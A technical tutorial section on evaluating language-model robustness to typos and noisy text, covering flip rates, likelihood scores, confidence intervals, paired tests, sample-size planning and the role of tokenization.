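A weighted average is more useful when the evaluator knows how corrupted the real input is. Suppose 80% of the corrupted messages that a service receives have errors in 5% of their characters, and the other 20% have errors in 10%. The average relative drop on those messages is then 11% for C and 1% for D. (Another one-number summary is a fitted decay rate, which the section on tokenization covers.)

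### Counting changed answers

Accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose typos turn 12 of 100 answers from right to wrong, turn 10 from wrong to right, and replace 5 wrong answers with different wrong answers. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, though 27% of the answers have changed.

Some researchers count only changes between right and wrong as flips, so they would report a flip rate of 22% for this example. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) describes flips this way in studying compressed models, which often had similar accuracy to the originals but gave different answers.

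*Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) counts every change of label. Under one kind of prompt change, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano both changed about 19.5% of their answers, but Qwen lost 6 points of accuracy and GPT lost 8. The paper attributes the difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong answers. Another possible explanation is that Qwen corrected more of its mistakes, and the two totals aren't enough to tell which happened. Reporting all three counts (right to wrong, wrong to right, and wrong to wrong) avoids this problem.

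Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of nonsense words before each question. They asked each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it, and calculated the change in accuracy for each question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overall accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, rose by 0.2 points, but its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by 4.8 points on average. On the worst-affected tenth of questions, its accuracy fell by 15.9 points. Mistral Large 3's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell by 3.0 points overall and by 53.2 points on the worst-affected tenth.

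Some flips happen even without corruption, because many systems choose their words partly at random. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, two runs on identical text will produce one right and one wrong answer half the time. Zhang and colleagues estimated this background level by resampling the answers to the clean questions and subtracted it from their results. A simpler check is to run the clean inputs twice and report the flip rate between those runs next to the rate for the noisy inputs.

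A low flip rate can also mean that a model is consistently wrong. GPT-4.1 was very stable on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, but it got only 3.8% of the original questions right.

### Why a likelihood score can improve as text gets worse

Some studies measure how well a model predicts text instead of whether it answers correctly. The usual score is negative log-likelihood (NLL). It is the sum that autoregressive models are trained to increase, with the sign reversed and averaged over the $T$ tokens of a text:

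$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. A lower NLL means that the model found the text more predictable.

In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways. Besides NLL, they measured output divergence, which is the number of edits needed to turn the model's continuation of the clean text into its continuation of the corrupted text, divided by the length of the longer continuation. These are the results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with two kinds of corruption.

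| Severity (share of characters or tokens) | Random characters: NLL | Random characters: divergence | Random tokens: NLL | Random tokens: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.92 | 0 | 3.92 | 0 |
| 5% | 6.10 | 0.54 | 4.81 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 7.21 | 0.88 | 8.57 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 6.73 | 0.93 | 10.24 | 0.67 |

Judging by NLL alone, GPT-2 performs better when 50% of the characters are random than when 30% are, but its output moves further from the original as the share of random characters increases.

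The NLL probably falls because the tokenizer splits words damaged by random characters into short fragments. The text then has more tokens, and the model can predict many of them fairly easily because there are few single characters to choose from. Suppose a phrase with 30% of its characters corrupted has 10 tokens with an average NLL of 7.2, or 72 in total. If more corruption splits it into 13 tokens with an average of 6.7, the total rises to 87 even though the average falls.

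*Ask a Local* (2025) describes the same effect. If a tokenizer splits "Word" into "Wo" and "rd", the second piece is usually easier to predict than the first, so splitting words into more pieces tends to lower the average.

The other corruptions in the study support this explanation. Keyboard typos also break up words, and with them NLL fell too, from 7.19 at 30% corruption to 6.96 at 50%. NLL kept rising with corruptions that shuffle tokens, replace whole tokens or words, or substitute synonyms.

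The number of possible replacements also affects the NLL. The random characters came from a set of fewer than 100, and a model that gave 90 characters equal probability would have an NLL of $\ln 90$, or 4.5, per character. The random tokens came from GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000, for which equal probabilities would give an NLL of 10.8 per token.

Dividing by something other than the number of tokens removes part of the problem. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites the general principle: per-token scores are not comparable when the text is split differently, but scores are comparable if their denominator doesn't depend on the split. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) recommends bits per byte, which divides the total by the length of the text in bytes:

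$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_t \log_2 p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

This score would still mostly measure how random the corrupted text is. No model can predict a random character, so a high score on such text doesn't mean the model has failed to understand the message.

A better approach is to corrupt the question, leave the correct answer unchanged, and measure that answer's likelihood. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* for six Qwen and Gemma models on seven French tasks. They removed apostrophes, removed accents or added keyboard typos, at low and high severity, and calculated the probability each model gave each answer option. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the correct answer rose with severity for all six models. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.654 on clean text to 0.668 at low severity and 0.681 at high severity,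 while accuracy fell from 74.0% to 73.2% and 72.2%.

This version of NLL can show a loss of performance that doesn't change accuracy. If the probability of the correct option falls from 90% to 60%, the model still picks it, but its NLL on that question rises from 0.11 to 0.51. The two scores can also rank models differently. At high severity, Gemma-3-27B lost less accuracy than Gemma-3-4B (0.6 points compared with 1.3), but its NLL rose more (0.024 compared with 0.007).

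Output divergence also has a weakness, because two differently worded continuations can be equally good. For tasks with a correct answer, accuracy remains the main score, and the likelihood of that answer is a useful addition.

### Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness

Accurate models still need to be tested on noisy text. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, the most accurate model lost almost nine times as much to typos as a similar one. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026), which measured something different, argues that robustness largely follows from mastering a task. Across nine models and six datasets, performance explained 92.4% of the variation in its robustness score.

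| | Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 9 models on 6 datasets, from easy to very hard | 41 models on one dataset |
| Items | 100 per dataset | 500 |
| Changes | Paraphrases, number of solved examples, temperature, tabs instead of spaces, added random strings | Typos, lowercasing, missing punctuation, swapped words |
| Score | Share of items with the same answer in all 24 setups | Absolute drop for each change |

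The first study added tabs and random strings around the prompt but didn't misspell any words in it, so it doesn't show that accurate models can cope with typos. Its performance figure is also an average over all 24 setups, including the noisy ones, rather than accuracy on clean input alone.

Much of the strong relationship probably comes from comparing easy and hard datasets. Average accuracy ranged from 97% on movie reviews to 45% on graduate-level science questions, and models are more consistent on easy questions. A model that makes many mistakes is also very unlikely to give the same answer 24 times. If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right each time, it would be right all 24 times on $0.97^{24}$, or 48%, of the items. At 80% accuracy, it would be right all 24 times on only 0.5% of them.

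The models' consistency on the movie reviews was 81% to 94%, much higher than this calculation predicts. But a prediction that assumes independence is easy to exceed, because a model that can answer a question correctly will usually do so every time.

Among models tested on the same dataset, accuracy is a much weaker guide to robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had accuracies within a point of each other, but the larger model was consistent on 78% of the questions and the smaller one on only 56%. Xu and colleagues found a similar gap between two agents, Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max. Both scored 64.0 on the clean professional tasks, but the first lost 15.5% of that score and the second lost 43.1%. More capable models tended to lose less in that study, but the trend was weak and not statistically significant.

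The study of intent classifiers also compares models on a single dataset. These are the typo results it highlights, with noisy accuracy calculated from the other two figures.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Absolute drop | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 points | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 points | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 points | 61.1% |
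| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 points | 25.9% |

The most accurate model on clean text lost more than the two behind it, and the least accurate lost the most. Qwen2-7B-Instruct was more than nine points ahead of the other Qwen model on clean text, but the two were only one point apart on noisy text, or about five of the 500 items. That difference is too small to call either one better for users who make typos (the next section covers confidence intervals).

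The choice of score can create an apparent relationship between accuracy and robustness. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that larger models lost more points when MMLU questions were reworded, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. This may be partly because larger models usually start from higher scores. On four-option questions, if every model kept 80% of its performance above chance, a model with 85% clean accuracy would lose 12 points and one with 45% would lose 4. A fairer test of whether accurate models are more robust would compare many models on the same task with the same typos, using chance-corrected retention.

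## Seeds, paired comparisons and confidence intervals

If an evaluator repeated a robustness test with different questions or typos, the measured drop would change. A confidence interval shows how precise the measurement is. It is a range computed so that it would contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. To compute one correctly, an evaluator has to know what varies from one study to the next.

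### Four sources of variation

| Source | Why the result varies |
|---|---|
| Test items | Another set of questions might be easier, or less sensitive to typos |
| Noise draws | One typo may hit a key word, and another may hit a filler word |
| Decoding | Many systems choose their words partly at random |
| Training runs | Training again with a different seed, the number that fixes the random choices, produces a different model |

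Suppose an evaluator tests $n$ items and corrupts each one $K$ times independently. The average score over these inputs has a variance (the square of its standard deviation) of

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{nK}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{item}}$ measures how much items differ in their average score, and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ measures how much one item's score varies between corruptions. Now suppose there are also $T$ training runs, and each resulting model answers every corrupted input $R$ times. The variance becomes

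$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{decoding}}}{nKRT} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{training}}}{T}$$

The same formula works for the drop if each $\sigma^2$ describes the drop on an item instead of the item's score. The formula leaves out interactions, such as a training run that does badly on particular items.

| Change to the study | Terms that shrink |
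|---|---|
| More items | Item, noise, decoding |
| More noise draws per item | Noise, decoding |
| More answers per input | Decoding |
| More training runs | Training, decoding |

Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that adding test items can't reduce the training term, because a training seed affects the answers to all items at once. The same is true of any random choice shared by the whole test set. If an evaluator picks one simulated scanner at random and applies it to every document, adding documents won't show how much the choice of scanner matters.

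An example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) helps in choosing between more items and more noise draws. The model's chance of answering correctly is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 across items, so the variance between items is 1/12 and the average variance within an item is 1/6. Miller uses the example for repeated answers, but the arithmetic is the same for noise draws.

| Items | Noise draws per item | Corrupted inputs | 95% interval for noisy accuracy |
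|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | ±4.9 points |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | ±4.0 points |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | ±3.5 points |

Testing 800 items once is better than testing 200 items four times. Extra draws per item are useful when suitable items are scarce, or when the evaluator wants to know which individual questions are fragile. They are also somewhat more efficient when measuring a drop, because every new item then also needs a clean run. The best number of draws per item is then about $\sigma_{\text{noise}}/\sigma_{\text{item}}$, if all runs take the same amount of compute and decoding isn't random.

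One random draw per item is enough to compute a valid confidence interval for the average, because the variation between items already includes the variation from the draws.

### How large each source is

Romanou and colleagues split the variance in whether their models answered correctly into differences between items and differences between versions of the same item. Differences between versions accounted for up to half of the variance. This is an upper limit on the effect of the changed wording, because the researchers ran each version only once and couldn't separate that effect from randomness in decoding.

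Wang examined more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that randomness in decoding the answers usually added more variation to the difference in scores than the choice of questions did. When this is the case, averaging several answers per question narrows the confidence interval considerably.

Miller advises against removing this randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. In a true/false version of the earlier example, always picking the likelier answer eliminates the decoding variance but raises the item variance from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for a single run stays the same, and averaging repeated runs can no longer reduce it. For multiple-choice questions that need no written reasoning, it is better to use the probability the model assigns to the correct option as the score. In Miller's example, this cuts the variance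 by two thirds.

The spread across reruns of the same test cannot replace a confidence interval. Wang describes two models whose answers never change between runs and who get 50 and 52 of 100 true/false questions right. Every rerun would show the same two-point lead, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

### Bootstrapping items

The bootstrap estimates a confidence interval by building new test sets from the existing one. With 200 items, the evaluator draws 200 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator calculates the drop on this new set and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

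Resampling must keep each item's clean score together with its scores on every noise draw. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) does this with small Arabic test sets, keeping the results from every model and training seed together for each item. The method works no matter how closely those results are related.

The mistake to avoid is treating 200 items with 10 draws each as 2,000 independent scores. In Miller's example, resampling the 2,000 scores separately would give an interval of about ±2.2 points, when the correct one is ±4.4. A standard formula from survey sampling, which Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applies to language models, gives the factor by which the variance grows:

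$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of scores in each group, and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores in the same group. With 10 draws per item and a correlation of 1/3, the variance is four times as large and the interval twice as wide. If the typos changed none of the answers, $\rho$ would be 1, and the 10 draws would give no more information than one.

The opposite mistake is to resample items and then resample the noise draws within each item, which counts the noise variance twice and makes the interval too wide.

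Items can also be related to each other. A reading test may have several questions about one passage, and if the evaluator corrupts the passage once, the same corruption affects all of its questions. The evaluator should then resample whole passages. Miller compared standard errors (the standard deviation of an average over repeated studies) with and without this kind of grouping. Grouping made them 3.05 times as large on DROP and 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, both reading tests, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics questions in many languages. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), resampling groups of six related comparisons widened the intervals by 11% to 27% and did not change the ranking of the models.

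Resampling groups produces intervals that are too narrow when there are only a few groups. Qiu tested a small mathematics model on 100 problems at a time. The standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants of each of ten templates. In the ten-template tests, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling templates raised this to 85%, still short of 95%. The remedy is to use more templates, or to widen the interval using a correlation estimated from earlier results.

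### A paired comparison with 200 items

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, with one noise draw each. It gets 160 right on clean text (80%) and 150 right on noisy text (75%).

| | Right on noisy text | Wrong on noisy text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 142 | 18 | 160 |
| Wrong on clean text | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

An unpaired calculation treats the two accuracies as if they came from different sets of questions:

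$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \cdot 0.20}{200} + \frac{0.75 \cdot 0.25}{200}} = 0.082$$

This gives a drop of 5 points ± 8.2, or anything from a 3-point gain to a 13-point loss.

A paired comparison uses the change on each item. The 174 items with the same result both times contribute a change of zero, whether they were easy or hard. Only the 18 lost and 8 gained items contribute anything else:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{(18+8)/200 - (10/200)^2}{200}} = 0.049$$

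The drop is now 5 ± 4.9 points, an interval from 0.1 to 9.9. Pairing narrowed the interval by 40% without extra runs, but it requires the result for each item, so a reader can't compute the paired interval from two published accuracies.

Wang found that pairing usually helps less than this in comparisons between two different models. The standard error of the difference in their accuracy is often about the same as that of a single model's accuracy. This rule of thumb would give ±5.5 points for the drop in the 200-item example. It is a useful rough check on published results without intervals.

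### Why the exact test disagrees

The exact McNemar test uses only the 26 items whose result changed. If typos made no difference on average, each of those items would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8:

$$p = 2\sum_{x=0}^{8} \binom{26}{x} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} \approx 0.076$$

By the usual threshold of 0.05, this drop is not statistically significant. Yet the paired interval excludes zero, which suggests that it is.

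The exact test and the paired interval disagree because 26 coin tosses can produce only certain p-values. A split of 18 to 8 gives 0.076, and the next possible split, 19 to 7, gives 0.029. To keep false alarms at or below 5%, the exact test needs a split of at least 19 to 7, so its actual false-alarm rate is 2.9%. The paired interval approximates these separate values with a smooth normal curve, so it is less strict, but its false-alarm rate can slightly exceed 5%.

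Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided exact p-value.

| Version | Average false-alarm rate | Highest false-alarm rate | p-value for 18 lost, 8 gained |
|---|---|---|---|
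| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.076 |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% | 0.052 |
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% | 0.0499 |

The evidence for a drop is therefore borderline. With one fewer lost item, the paired interval would also have included zero. An evaluator should choose the method before seeing the results, since here the choice determines whether the p-value is below 0.05.

Tango's score interval always agrees with its matching test because both come from the same formula (*Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values*). McNemar's test needs a single right-or-wrong result for each item in each condition, so when items have several noise draws, averaging the draws and bootstrapping the items is simpler.

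### Comparing the drops of two models

Suppose a second model's accuracy on the same test falls from 70% to 66%, with 20 items lost and 12 gained. The drop is 4 points, with an interval from −1.5 to 9.5. The first model's drop is significant and the second's isn't, but this does not show that the second model is more robust.

To compare them, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their drops:

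$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[(\text{clean}_{A,i} - \text{noisy}_{A,i}) - (\text{clean}_{B,i} - \text{noisy}_{B,i})\right]$$

Here $D$ is 1 point. If the two models' losses on individual items are unrelated, the interval for $D$ is about ±7.4 points, so either model could easily be more robust. Giving both models the same corrupted texts usually narrows the interval, because a typo that hides a key word tends to harm both.

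Gelman and Stern (2006) made the general point in *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, and it applies well beyond results near the threshold. A blog post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second, but the two results are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If the results are equally precise, the standard error of their difference is 1.4 times as large as that of either one, so the gap is about 1.1 of its own standard errors, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.28. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, say that inferring a difference in this way is a very common error and recommend a single test comparing the two effects directly.

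In Zhu and colleagues' test of GPT-5.4 on 400 items, corrupted input lowered accuracy by 5.4 points more with high reasoning than with reasoning off. If the losses in the two settings are unrelated, the confidence interval for that difference could be anywhere from about ±4.5 to ±7.0 points, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. The overall accuracies therefore aren't enough to tell whether reasoning made the model less robust.

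The difference between two Qwen models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* is more convincing, although it rests on a single noise draw. Their drops differ by 10.4 points, and even an unpaired calculation gives an interval of ±8.4 points.

A drop that isn't significant also doesn't prove that a model is robust. To show robustness, an evaluator should decide in advance on the largest acceptable loss, such as 3 points, and check that the whole interval is below it. The second model's interval extends to 9.5 points, so it fails this check.

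### What a few training runs can show

Someone who only wants to know whether an existing model copes with typos can ignore the training term. It matters when the claim is about a training method, such as denoising, because another seed might have produced a more or less robust model.

Results can differ widely between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds and tested each model on 1,000 items. The choice of items alone gave an uncertainty of ±3.4 points, and the variation between runs was roughly twice that. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports an accuracy variance of 12.83 across five seeds on the reasoning task COPA, a standard deviation of 3.6 points.

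With only a few runs, the evaluator estimates the standard deviation from very little data. The t-distribution allows for this by widening the interval. For $T$ runs with standard deviation $s$, the half-width is $t \cdot s/\sqrt{T}$, where $t$ depends on the number of runs.

| Training runs | Value of $t$ | 95% half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 9.0 standard deviations |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.5 standard deviations |
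| 5 | 2.78 | 1.2 standard deviations |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.7 standard deviations |

If three runs show drops of 4, 5 and 7 points, the average drop is 5.3 points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 9.1. Five runs with the same standard deviation would halve the width of that interval. On COPA, with the standard deviation above, five runs would still leave an uncertainty of about ±4.4 points.

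Pairing runs by seed can narrow the confidence interval. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compared models with and without an extra training stage on artificial bracket sequences, using three seeds. Models without the stage scored 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and adding it raised those scores by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The average gain, with its confidence interval, is about 1.8 ± 0.3 points. The interval covers only the variation between runs, because all the models were evaluated on the same tests.

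*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) released 25 versions of BERT that differed only in their training seeds, along with the Multi-Bootstrap, a procedure that accounts for variation in both seeds and test items. It resamples training runs and items separately, then averages the scores of the sampled runs on the sampled items. When two methods start from the same pre-trained models, the procedure resamples their matching runs together. Otherwise, it resamples each method's runs separately.

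The Multi-Bootstrap needs more than a few seeds. Three runs give only ten different resampled sets, and resampling them underestimates the training variance by a third on average. A confidence interval based on the t-distribution is safer with so few runs.

The stage of training that the evaluator repeats also matters. Fine-tuning the public BART model five times still tests only one pre-training run, so the results can support a claim about that model but not about denoising pre-training in general.

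### Intervals for small tests

The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval (the estimate ± 1.96 standard errors) relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores approximately follow a normal curve. The formula can fail badly in small tests. If a model gets all 20 questions right, its estimated standard error is zero and the interval is 100% ± 0.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests in which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. The bootstrap was also unreliable, and paired comparisons had the same problem. For a single accuracy $\hat p$, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or Wilson's, which is

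$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it gives 84% to 100%. The Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely, is almost the same.

A simple correction for paired comparisons adds one lost item, one gained item and two to the total number of items before using the paired formula. If none of 20 answers change between clean and noisy text, the uncorrected interval is 0 ± 0 and the corrected one is 0 ± 13 points. In the 200-item example, the correction moves the lower limit from 0.1 to −0.1 and the upper limit from 9.9 to 10.0, so the interval includes zero. Relative drops and chance-corrected retention are ratios, so they need a different method. With a large test, the evaluator can recalculate the ratio in each bootstrap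 sample.

### Testing many severity levels

Each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real drop. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. With 20, such as five severity levels for each of four corruptions, it is 64%. Tests on the same items are correlated, so the real figures are usually lower, but still above 5%.

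The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With five severity levels, the threshold for each test falls from 5% to 1%, and the interval for the 5-point drop widens from ±4.9 to ±6.5 points. This is stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related. *Biostatistics as a Tool for Medical Research* mentions Dunnett's test, which compares several conditions with one control. Clean text is a natural control, but the standard test assumes separate groups, and here every condition uses the same items.

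The bootstrap can take this overlap into account:

1. Draw a new set of items and calculate the drop at every severity level.
2. For each level, find how far this drop is from the original one, in standard errors, and keep the largest distance.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the value that 95% of the largest distances stay below.
4. Use that value instead of 1.96 for all the intervals.

The resulting intervals cover the whole degradation curve at once. The evaluator can instead choose one main result in advance, such as the average drop weighted by how often each severity occurs in real input. That result needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and the evaluator can report the others as exploratory.

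Comparing many models creates the same problem. 41 models form 820 pairs, so about 41 pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if all the models were equally robust. If a pair is singled out because its measured difference is the largest, the true difference is probably smaller. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate paired and grouped intervals from a table of per-item results and correct for multiple comparisons.

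### Choosing the number of items in advance

An evaluator should first decide on the smallest drop worth detecting, $\delta$, and on the power, which is the probability of detecting it. With 80% power and a 5% threshold, Miller's formula for the number of items is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the true difference between the clean and noisy conditions. The other terms are the within-item variances for the two conditions, each divided by the number of answers per item in that condition. With one clean and one noisy answer per item, scored right or wrong, the sum in parentheses reduces to $f - \delta^2$, where $f$ is the share of items lost or gained.

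| Items lost or gained | To detect a 2-point drop | 3-point drop | 5-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,950 items | 860 items | 310 items |
| 13% | 2,540 items | 1,130 items | 400 items |
| 20% | 3,920 items | 1,740 items | 620 items |

In the 200-item example, 13% of the items switched between correct and incorrect when the input was corrupted. At that rate, a 200-item test has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true 5-point drop, and 80% power would take 400 items. Detecting a 5-point difference between two such models' drops with the same power takes about 800 items, because both drops are uncertain.

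A pilot test can estimate $f$. If the items come in groups, the evaluator should also multiply $n$ by the survey-sampling factor given earlier. Public results from other models can help estimate this factor. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Qiu used ten earlier systems to predict how much choosing 40 tasks from only a few repositories would widen the spread of scores. When the tasks came from two or more repositories, the prediction was within about 3% of the typical result for 119 other systems.

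When the number of items is fixed, using more answers or noise draws per item can still make smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, raising the number of answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Beyond ten answers, differences between items account for most of the variance, and only adding items would lower it much further.

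## How tokenization changes the effect of a typo

Typos can reduce two models' accuracy by different amounts because the models were trained differently or because their tokenizers split the misspelled words differently. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by starting from single bytes (one per English letter) and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token. To split new text, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order.

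Here is an invented tokenizer that has learned only four merges.

| Step | "apple" | "applle" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | a · p · p · l · e | a · p · p · l · l · e |
| Merge l and e | a · p · p · le | a · p · p · l · le |
| Merge p and p | a · pp · le | a · pp · l · le |
| Merge a and pp | app · le | app · l · le |
| Merge app and le | apple | app · l · le |

The extra "l" blocks the last merge, so one token becomes three. The model has to recognize the fruit from pieces that also occur in many unrelated words. Real tokenizers have the same problem. In an example from *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a misspelling of "doctor" becomes the tokens "doc" and "tro". Common misspellings can remain whole, because a tokenizer trained on web text may have a single token for "teh".

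A typo can change how a tokenizer splits a word, which complicates comparisons of training methods. Suppose typos lower a denoising model's score by 5 points and an autoregressive model's by 9. If the models use different tokenizers, the 4-point difference could come from the training objective, the tokenizer or both.

Altıntaş and colleagues isolated the tokenizer's effect by training 14 models with about one billion parameters each. The models had the same architecture, mix of training text, number of training steps, and starting values for any tokens they shared. The test questions, in five languages, included typos, scanning errors, missing accents and unusual Unicode characters. ByT5, which treats every byte as a token, and TokenMonster, which looks ahead before choosing a split, made models substantially more robust than the standard tokenizers did.

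The ByT5 model was more robust despite training on much less text. The study trained each model on 100 billion tokens, which came to about 100 gigabytes of text for ByT5 and 471 gigabytes for the Gemma-2 tokenizer.

### Dropped words and changed characters

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared how quickly different models degrade as noise increases. They used four kinds of noise: random character substitutions, substitutions from neighboring keys, simulated scanning errors, and dropped words. They tested 13 noise rates between 0 and 50%, measured as a share of words for dropped words and as a share of characters for the other three.

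Nine of the models were sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers (a vector) so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score, $\rho$, was the correlation between the vectors' similarity and human ratings of how similar the sentences were. The researchers fitted this curve to each model:

$$\frac{\rho(\varepsilon)}{\rho(0)} = A e^{-k\varepsilon} + (1-A)$$

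Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise rate, $k$ sets how quickly the score falls, and $A$ is the share of the clean score that noise can eventually remove. For all nine models, $A$ was about 1, so their fitted curves fall toward zero.

For dropped words, $k$ was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model. With $k = 1.5$, the formula predicts that a model keeps 86% of its score when 10% of words are missing and 64% when 30% are missing. The measured ranges were 87% to 89% and 63% to 65%.

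With random characters, $k$ ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. The curve also fits less well. At a 10% rate, it predicts that models keep 42% to 57% of their score, but they kept 51% to 63%. The measured scores therefore show the effect of light character noise better than $k$ does.

The researchers also tested 18 autoregressive models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's next-token probabilities after clean and noisy text using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 0.69 when they don't overlap. The divergence measures how much the output changes, not whether an answer is still correct. The table gives the spread between models, which is the standard deviation of their normalized scores divided by the mean.

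| Models | Dropped words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| 9 sentence-embedding models | 2.2% | 14.2% |
| 18 autoregressive models | 2.0% | 4.8% |

Realistic character errors gave similar results to random ones. The spread for keyboard typos was 11.4% among the embedding models and 5.5% among a subset of eight autoregressive models.

For embedding models, the size of the loss doesn't explain how much the models' scores differ. Dropping 30% of words and changing 10% of characters caused losses of similar size, but the scores covered a range of 2 points with dropped words and 12 points with changed characters.

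Tao and colleagues used one noise seed for these measurements. They report that changing the seed moved the averages by less than 0.3%, because each average covered at least 1,000 inputs, but an appendix gives a variation of 2.3% for the sentence-similarity test, which has 1,379 pairs. Both figures are small compared with the 12-point range under character noise. However, a 2.3% variation would make it hard to rank models under word noise, where they differ by only about 2%. The researchers used ten seeds for the more sensitive comparison of models before and after training.

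### How much the tokenizer explains

The researchers attribute the wider spread under character noise to re-splitting. They counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the clean token sequence into the noisy one. At equal noise rates, character noise changed 4 to 10 times as many tokens as dropping words did.

Comparing character changes with dropped words at equal rates exaggerates the difference between them, because changing 10% of characters damages far more than 10% of words. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and dropping one word altered 1.0 to 1.7, so a character change altered 1.6 to 3.7 times as many tokens.

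Several results support this explanation. Among embedding models that share a tokenizer, the spread under character noise was 5.6% in one group and 8.6% in another, compared with 14.2% overall, though models in a group also tend to be related in other ways. Another test kept the share of corrupted characters constant but concentrated the damage in longer blocks. Noise in blocks of 12 characters changed half as many tokens as single-character noise, and the spread between models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%.

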